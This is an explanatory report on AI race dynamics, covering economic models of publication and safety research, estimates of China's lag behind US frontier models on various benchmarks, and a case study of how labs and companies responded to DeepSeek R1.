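In Gan's model, the benefit of publication is that it lowers investment in capability research. Economists usually see this effect as a drawback, and patents exist because inventors invest less when they can't keep an advantage.

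Gan lists three ways real publication falls short. Labs publish their findings after a delay, which gives them a head start until then. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to race again, as hidden capabilities do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

The result has two further limits that matter for Chinese developers. It holds only if every lab publishes. If followers publish and the leading labs don't, a leading lab still gains a head start from its own secret research and also benefits from the followers' findings. The model also covers only the risk of AI escaping its developers' control, so it leaves out harm people might do with published methods or weights.

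### When findings reach a foreign follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the missing foreign rival. It advances at a rate of

its own research + δ × (the leader's capability − its own capability),

where δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. In the main example, δ is about 11% and the follower starts six months behind. Learning from the leader supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

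The 81% figure rests on the assumption, rather than a measurement, that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a stationary leader. The more certain result is that when methods spread abroad faster, a leader has less time to pause before a rival overtakes it. Publication by American labs could therefore give them less reason to race each other but give the US government more reason to race China.

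In the same model, by contrast, shared safety work can help an agreement between two countries to pause last longer. Such an agreement becomes harder to sustain as growing computing power shortens the time needed for a secret breakout. In Gan's example, it can last 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out matching safety research and can verify it, it can last 25.5 months, because cooperation is worth more and breaking out is worth less.

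A leader could also make its help conditional. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and, in return, the follower stays out of the most dangerous research. The leader can't publish everything, or it would have nothing left to offer. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to pursue nuclear weapons. Sharing knowledge works in some cases where paying the follower doesn't, because a follower that keeps receiving knowledge can still threaten to rejoin the race. If the leader only pays, it has no reason to continue once it is far enough ahead. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the leader's advantage is neither too large nor too small.

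### Spending a safety gain on speed

People often respond to safer equipment by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in AI. A lab has to cover a fixed distance in capability, which takes 24/v months at speed v. The chance of catastrophe is hv, where h is the hazard per unit of speed. If the lab minds a catastrophe as much as 120 months of delay, it chooses the speed that minimises

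24/v + 120hv.

With h at 20%, the best speed is 1. A new safety method then halves h to 10%.

| | Speed | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 1 | 24 | 20% |
| New method, same speed | 1 | 24 | 10% |
| New method, lab chooses its speed again | 1.4 | 17 | 14% |
| New method, and a close rival doubles the cost of each month's delay | 2 | 12 | 20% |

The lab gives up about 40% of the safety gain to move faster. In the last row, pressure from a rival cancels the whole gain, so a follower that supplied the new method and also doubled the lab's loss from delay would leave the risk unchanged.

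Gan similarly finds that faster racing offsets part of the benefit of better safety research. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

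Greater risk-taking can also fully offset better safety methods. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single lab whose benefits from capability have no ceiling. If the lab regards a world without AI as being as bad as a catastrophe, it accepts a 63% risk of catastrophe however good its safety methods are. If it thinks a world without AI is better than a catastrophe, better safety methods can raise the risk, because the lab may deploy systems it would otherwise have left alone. The post gives the example of aeroplanes. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

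### When better safety makes a race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues find the same reversal in a race between two states. At each step, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build. If it knows enough, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that masters the technology completely can deploy it without risk.

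In one of their examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, the leader is one step ahead, and deploying a weaker version carries a 5% risk. The risk of deploying the most powerful version varies. The last column shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the example's parameters using the safest equilibrium in each case.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
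|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the follower catches up, both deploy weaker versions | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the follower waits; if they draw level, both deploy their most powerful versions | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful versions | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful versions | 6% |

Research that cut the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% would roughly quadruple the chance of disaster, because both states would stop holding back. Even a cut to 6% would leave the chance of disaster higher than it was at 22%. Below about 17%, however, both states are already taking the most dangerous option available, so every further improvement in safety lowers the chance of disaster.

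The more hostile states are to each other, the more risk they accept to deploy the most powerful version of a technology. Safety knowledge is therefore more likely to help when rivals are hostile and already reckless, and more likely to backfire when they are cautious. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough, or try to make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

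The table shows jumps partly because the model gives each state only a few options. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which developers choose from a continuous range of options. The group that built it includes the same three researchers. Risk compensation can cancel out small safety improvements in that model too. But according to the post, an improvement is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice, because that result requires restrictive assumptions.

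In Stafford and colleagues' model, the spread of capability methods makes a race riskier if the follower is weak or only moderately hostile, because such a follower would otherwise have waited. But it lowers the overall risk if the follower is hostile and has a fair chance of winning, since that follower would gamble on technology it barely understands anyway, and catching up lets it get the same performance more safely.

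### Cheaper computing power and the cost of safety

Many of the methods that followers publish reduce the computing power needed to train or run a model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study something close to this: a change in the price of computing power. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

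s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ), with performance p = B × Xₚ^β.

Xₛ and Xₚ are the amounts of computing power a developer uses for safety and performance. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve as it increases. The important number is θ, which sets how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, this factor is 1.19 if θ is 0.5 and 0.71 if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when it is above. They checked this by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove it in general. They also cite an early finding that language models become more helpful and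 more harmless at similar rates as they grow, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't measure θ.

Unlike cheaper chips, a better training method may improve performance without improving safety. In the equations, it raises B. If every developer adopts it and spending stays the same, nobody's chance of winning changes, but safety becomes harder for all to achieve whenever θ is above zero.

The effect also depends on which developer benefits most. Jensen and colleagues find that when θ is high, a modest subsidy does more harm if it goes to the less productive developer, because it narrows the gap between the two developers. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the less productive one is better, since a wider gap would push it to cut corners on safety. A very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safe in either case, because its rivals can no longer compete.

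### When a publishing follower makes the field safer

None of these papers models the actual situation, in which many followers publish and most leading labs keep their best methods private. The mechanisms they do model have different implications for it.

| Model | What spreads | Safer if | Less safe if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, on competing labs | Capability methods | The leading labs also publish, fully and at once | The leading labs use the follower's findings and keep their own private |
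| Gan, on two countries | Capability methods | They don't help a rival country catch up | They shorten the time a leader can pause |
| Stafford and colleagues | Capability methods | They help a hostile follower that would otherwise gamble | They help a follower that would otherwise wait |
| Stafford and colleagues | Safety knowledge | Developers already deploy the strongest systems they can | Developers are holding back and the improvement is too small |
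| Jensen and colleagues | Methods that act like cheaper computing power | Safety gets only a little harder as performance rises (θ < α/β) | Safety gets much harder as performance rises (θ > α/β) |

The effect of spreading safety knowledge depends largely on whether developers are holding back because of the risks. *Notes on risk compensation* guessed that AI labs were not yet showing much restraint, and so would have little to relax if safety improved, but that this could well change as systems became more dangerous. For example, a lab might delay or withhold a model because of its dangers, then release it once a better safeguard was available.

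## Measurements of how far foreign developers trail and how fast the frontier moves

In the models above, a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from about one month to ten. Most measure how long ago the best American AI model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. These estimates depend on the choice of tests and AI models, and on the method used when no two models have the same score.

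### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one scale. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, k, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

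score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known results at once, so models don't need to be tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Epoch AI measures China's lag behind the United States by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding how long it has been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was four months at its smallest.

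DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, shows how much the matching rule matters. In the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, R1 has 139.7. No American frontier model has exactly that score, and the nearest are OpenAI's o1-mini, at 136.6, and o1, at 142.7.

- Matched with the frontier model just below it, o1-mini (12 September 2024), R1 was 130 days behind, or 4.3 months.
- Matched with the one just above it, o1 (17 December 2024), it was 34 days behind, or 1.1 months.

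The first figure is too high because R1 was better than o1-mini, and the second is too low because R1 was worse than o1. A compromise is to draw a straight line through the scores of the American frontier models and find when it reached R1's score. Epoch AI's line reached it in mid-November 2024, a lag of 2.2 months.

The same calculation for other models gives these lags behind the American frontier, in months:

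| Model | Release | ECI | Matched just below | Trend line | Matched just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |

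The choice of rule matters most for R1, because o1 had just raised the frontier by six points. Under all three rules, R1 was closer to the frontier than the later models in the table. A developer's lag can also differ from its country's. Four days before V4 Pro, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.0 and was only five to six months behind.

### CAISI's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests American and foreign models. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, and in November it found the same of Kimi K2 Thinking. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months.

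CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and combined them with a method from exam scoring called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, so that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

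V4 Pro's results varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
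| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The mathematics test can't separate these models because they all score close to 100%. V4 Pro is furthest behind on the last three tests, and CAISI gives those tests half of the total weight. It weights the five areas equally, and the puzzles and the hacking challenges are each the only test in their area, so each counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. PortBench counts for half of software engineering. V4 Pro's hacking score is also an estimate from a sample of the challenges. Another reasonable weighting could give a shorter lag.

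CAISI also wrote two of those three tests, and outsiders can't check PortBench because it is private. The Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, has an interest in whether Chinese developers appear to be behind. CAISI's report addresses part of this concern, since CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. Neither step justifies the weighting. The ECI provides better support, with scores of 149.2 for V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI is independent of the US government and uses a different mix of tests, yet it puts V4 Pro at almost the same level.

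In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model roughly level with GPT-5.2 overall, which put it six months behind. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, slightly below V4 Pro and well below Opus 4.8's 61%.

The fall from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because the results for GLM-5.2 leave out abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro did badly. The results also depend on test conditions. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. It also switched off the American models' external safety filters, so it measured the most those models could do, which can be more than the public versions allow.

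### Why other measures show a smaller gap

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, reports a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in ratings based on users' votes. Users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and a formula turns their choices into ratings. A percentage difference between these ratings means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the top model were rated 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and users would prefer the top model's answer about 56% of the time. Votes also reflect what people like in everyday answers, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models.

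Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese models at 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in 2026. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. But the DeepSeek model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. When scores are this high, many models can fall within a few points of each other.

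The choice of tests greatly affects the measured gap, even when it is expressed in months. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, but scaling01 found it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which ranked it third in the world in July. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and it doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. It may be a good guide to which model is useful at work, but it is a weaker guide to general ability. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks lean further in this direction, with two-thirds covering images or agent tasks and none covering cyber or biological skills.

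A follower can also seem closer to the frontier if the comparison leaves out the newest frontier model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek V3 on a composite of four tests, and GPT-4o scored 95.5 to V3's 94.1. V3 came out in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o but nine days after o1, and was almost ten points behind o1 on the ECI.

Leaked answers are another reason for the disagreement. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Private tests are probably a better guide to how well models handle new problems, although outsiders can't inspect the questions.

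By late November 2026, Chinese models again trailed by a wide margin on the Artificial Analysis index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. A recent change to the index's tests had slightly hurt Chinese models, so these scores aren't directly comparable with July's. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. According to Tom's Hardware, tighter limits on chips and distillation could since have pushed Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

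### Open-weight models in 2026

Most leading Chinese models have open weights and most American frontier models don't, so the gap between open and closed models is often used as a guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI estimates both gaps but uses different rules for each, so combining the estimates into a trend would be a mistake.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed models by three months on average. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of those samples. This rule favors open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

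The gap in points, which averaged eight, also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. So the four-month figure doesn't show that China had nearly halved its earlier seven-month lag. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that open models have always been six to 18 months behind, a much wider range.

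### Cyber skills

A rival's general ability may matter less for safety than its ability to do specific dangerous tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware describes this as the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

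A gap of a few months can make a large difference on some tasks, as a test of Kimi K3 shows. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how models tried to turn 41 known faults in Chrome into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 faults on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

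In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so the test exaggerates what these models could do to a well-protected company. But an open-weight model that succeeds once in ten attempts could be dangerous, because a user can keep trying.

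### Followers outside China

Mistral is much further behind than the Chinese developers. Its Medium 3.5 model, from April 2026, scores 142.5 on the ECI, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and DeepSeek's updated R1 from May 2025. That puts Mistral roughly 16 months behind the American frontier and 11 months behind DeepSeek.

The Gulf and South Korea have no recent scores on the index. The newest of the Emirati Falcon models in Epoch AI's list dates from May 2024 and scores 109, about as much as Meta's Llama 65B from February 2023. The Falcon model was small, so its score may understate what its developer could do. LG's EXAONE models aren't in the list. By these measurements, China is the only foreign country whose developers are close enough to put much pressure on the leading labs through capability alone.

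### What a lag in release dates leaves out

All these estimates compare public releases, but labs have models that they haven't released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its employees had been using it since 24 February. A lag measured from release dates leaves out those six weeks, as well as models that labs keep private for longer.

For the same reason, careful testing makes a lab's lead look smaller. If an American lab spends an extra month on safety tests and a Chinese lab doesn't, the measured gap shrinks by a month even though neither has become better at building models. scaling01 guesses that more thorough testing by American labs hides about a month of their lead.

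A lab deciding whether to delay a release also needs to know how soon a rival will match its newest model, not just how long ago the lab passed the rival's current level. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese ECI scores and estimated that China would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Extending the separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement. These estimates are all longer than Kimi K3's lag of about five months. They are also less certain, because they assume that recent rates of progress will continue and depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

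Public opinion doesn't follow these numbers closely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that people kept describing China as catching up or even winning while evaluations consistently put its models months behind. An impressive release could therefore put pressure on the labs even if it barely changes the measured gap.

### Whether the frontier sped up

The frontier sped up, as it might have if Chinese competition had made the leading labs race, but the change came too early for DeepSeek R1 to have caused it. Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten record-setting models without step-by-step reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and that line rises by six points a year. A second line, fitted to the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year.

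The faster trend began four months before R1 and three months before DeepSeek V3, and OpenAI must have begun work on its reasoning models well before releasing them. R1 therefore cannot have started the faster trend. Earlier Chinese competition is also an unlikely cause, since the best Chinese models were still about a year behind in mid-2024.

R1 could still have helped to keep the pace high, or raised it further. The trend lines are a weak test of this because only two of the record-setting reasoning models came out before R1. Scores did not jump immediately after R1. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, when the first response to R1 should have appeared, the frontier gained 7.3 points, or about 11.5 a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gained 12.5 points, or about 15 a year. Labs may have needed several months to turn a decision to speed up into better models,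 so the later speed-up could be a delayed response to R1. It could equally be the result of more computing power, better training methods or competition between American labs.

Record-setting models also did not become much more frequent in the year after R1. Epoch AI's list contains six from 2024 and seven from 2025. Labs could have rushed out other models that set no record, which this count would not include.

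More recent scores suggest that progress may have sped up again. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, just above the 90% range around its trend line, which had pointed to about 168 for that date. One model isn't enough to establish a new trend. The best Chinese model was well behind on the Artificial Analysis index at the time, so if the frontier is accelerating again, close competition from a Chinese developer is not the obvious explanation.

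The ECI measures what models can do, so it provides no direct evidence of how careful developers are. A lab could keep improving its models by 14 points a year whether it halved its safety testing or doubled it.

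## A case study: how companies and governments responded to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 is the best case for testing the claim that international competition speeds up the AI race, because it surprised many people at once and was closer to the American frontier than most later Chinese models. This section mainly compares the 90 days before R1's release on 20 January 2025 with the 90 days after it, although some decisions took until August. Some people saw the shock coming, which makes the comparison less reliable.

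### Three possible dates for the shock

DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online in November 2024. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from that month, reported that the preview performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests, and that DeepSeek promised to release the finished model openly. On 26 December, DeepSeek released V3, the model R1 was built on, and reported that training it cost only $5.6 million. It released R1 on 20 January 2025.

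Most of the public noticed R1 a week after its release. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US store, so *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) uses that date for the peak of public attention. Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86% the same day. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported that the company lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then.

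The date from which to measure a response depends on who was responding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company had followed DeepSeek for more than a year and had taken notice of V3 in December. A rival lab could have begun to respond before R1 came out, but a politician who learned about DeepSeek from the news had no reason to act until the last week of January.

The fall in share prices is weaker evidence of a threat to the leading labs than it looks. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compared closing share prices on 24 and 27 January. Nvidia fell 17% and an index of chip companies fell 9.1%, but Microsoft fell only 2.1%, and Meta rose 1.9%. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips, not that American AI companies would lose their customers. This is uncertain, because companies were also reporting earnings at the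 time and Taboga does not try to separate the effect of R1 from that of other news.

### An expected fall in costs or a "Sputnik moment"

In late January, Amodei (2025) argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that investors had misread the news. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the American models it resembled were trained, so a model of equal quality should already have been three to four times cheaper. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which Amodei counted as another factor of two. Amodei therefore called a cost about eight times lower "totally normal, totally 'on trend'" (quoted in Data Center Dynamics).

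The figures are roughly consistent. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few" tens of millions. He thought R1 was less of an achievement than V3. R1 added a stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers, as OpenAI had done with o1. Developers were spending so little on this stage that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought large gains, so several companies could build good reasoning models at about the same time.

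Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving. He also expected cheaper methods to increase spending, because labs would use the savings to train better models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and favours strict export controls, which the essay defends, so Amodei had reasons to play down R1 as a product and to stress China's long-term strength. But the cost argument doesn't depend on those motives, and other people can check it.

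On 26 January, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison implies that a rival had shown an unexpected ability and that the United States had to mobilise. R1's capability partly supports this, since it trailed the American frontier by only one to four months on Epoch AI's index. But the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States did, whereas DeepSeek matched a kind of model that OpenAI had released four months earlier.

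These commentators disagreed more about how surprising R1 was than about whether to compete harder. Amodei wanted tighter limits on chips, and many who compared R1 to Sputnik wanted fewer limits on American companies.

### Releases in the 90 days before and after

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called R1 impressive work but saw no new scientific advance in it. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that R1 strengthened the case for an American standard in open models. Elon Musk, head of xAI, endorsed claims that DeepSeek had many more chips than it had disclosed.

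Their main releases were:

| Lab | 22 October 2024 to 19 January 2025 | 20 January to 20 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT search, full o1, Sora video generator; preview of o3 | Operator (23 January), o3-mini (31 January), deep research (2 February), GPT-4.5 (27 February), GPT-4.1 (14 April), o3 and o4-mini (16 April) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash and a reasoning version, both experimental | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), Gemma 3 (12 March), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March) |
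| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 (5 April) |
| xAI | Grok 2 for free users | Grok 3 (17 February) |

OpenAI clearly released more in the second period, and Google somewhat more. Anthropic released one model, down from two. But several of the later releases were well under way before R1. OpenAI had shown o3 in December, and Musk had promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024. A count of releases can't distinguish models that labs rushed out because of R1 from models that were simply ready.

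### What OpenAI brought forward

The strongest evidence of acceleration is a post that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 27 January. After praising R1, Altman wrote, "We will pull up some releases." Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reported that he then said OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap. The post was partly a message to investors, since OpenAI was raising money and the markets had just fallen. But Altman did cite a foreign developer as a reason to move faster, and he had little to gain from inventing that.

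It is harder to find a release that OpenAI brought forward because of R1. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and relatively cheap reasoning model, on 31 January. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) repeats a report by Wired that OpenAI had moved the date up because of R1. But Quartz had reported in December that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman said that the model was final and would launch in "a couple of weeks", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon*, and it came out exactly two weeks later. The public schedule therefore didn't change, though OpenAI may have been about to miss its deadline, and Wired may have known of a later internal date.

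The full o3 model came out late. In December, OpenAI had planned to release it shortly after o3-mini. In February, Altman said OpenAI would instead fold it into GPT-5, but in April he reversed that decision and delayed GPT-5 by a few months. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 11 weeks after o3-mini. Customers got some of o3's abilities earlier through deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February without having announced a date, so it is probably the best candidate for a hurried release.

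R1 had a clearer effect on who could use OpenAI's reasoning models. On 23 January, Altman promised o3-mini to free ChatGPT users (TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all*). Until then, only paying customers could use the company's reasoning models. In March, Altman told the technology newsletter Stratechery that DeepSeek had "convinced me to really think differently" about the free service, which would now also get GPT-5 (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). His statement is good evidence of DeepSeek's influence because it concerns an ordinary product decision and would be of little use in lobbying against regulation.

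Even so, when OpenAI launched its first reasoning models in September 2024, it had already said that it planned to give free users o1-mini, though it set no date. Two days before Altman's promise, Google had also released an improved reasoning model that people could try for free. DeepSeek probably led OpenAI to commit to a plan it already had.

On 6 February, OpenAI also began to give users a fuller account of how o3-mini reached its answers. It had previously hidden most of its models' reasoning steps, partly to stop rivals from copying them. Altman told Stratechery that hiding them had left room for someone else to have a "viral moment", and that R1 owed much of its popularity to being free and showing its reasoning.

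Giving more people access to a model can increase risk even if the model itself hasn't changed. The article *Reasoning in High Gear* notes that o3-mini was the first model OpenAI rated a medium risk for acting autonomously in harmful ways. Many more people could use it once it was free. But OpenAI had finished o3-mini before R1 came out, so the decision to make it free can't have shortened its development.

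### The return to open weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It had announced no such plan before R1. Altman first discussed the idea publicly on 31 January, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, but added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority", according to Willison, a programmer who recorded the answer.

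Chinese competition later became a more explicit reason. By August, Moonshot and Alibaba had also released strong open models. Altman said that without an American alternative the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models", and that this "loomed large" in the decision, though it was not the only factor (NDTV). People in the industry had told Fortune (2025) that businesses also wanted models they could adapt and inspect, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its lead over all its competitors shrank. Meta had been offering businesses open models since 2023.

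OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, an open model, is the best-documented case of foreign followers changing what a leading lab did. Here the practice of releasing open models also spread from followers to a leader, though slowly. At the end of March, OpenAI promised the model within months. In June, Altman postponed it to later in the summer, and on 11 July he postponed it again for more safety tests. Moonshot released Kimi K2 the same day. A strong Chinese open model therefore made gpt-oss more important to OpenAI's strategy, but the company did not skip the extra tests.

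### Spending after R1

None of the largest technology companies cut their chip orders after R1's release, as they might have if it had shown that companies could build frontier models with far fewer chips.

| Company | Before the market fell on 27 January | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80bn on AI data centres in the year to June 2025 (announced 3 January) | Kept to the plan |
| Meta | $60–65bn in 2025 (announced 24 January) | Raised to $64–72bn in April |
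| Alphabet | Spent about $53bn in 2024 | $75bn planned for 2025 (4 February); raised to $85bn in July |
| Amazon | Spent about $83bn in 2024 | About $100bn planned for 2025 (6 February) |

The figures are for capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners also announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. R1 had been released only a day earlier, so negotiations must have begun long before its release.

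Higher spending after R1 would fit the claim that competition speeds up the race, but it would also fit Amodei's argument that cheaper training makes it worthwhile to train better models. Spending was also rising quickly before DeepSeek became famous. A few days after the market fell, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what R1 meant for Meta's investment. In a post on 27 January, Altman rejected the idea that AI progress would need less computing power, but he had been seeking more of it for years.

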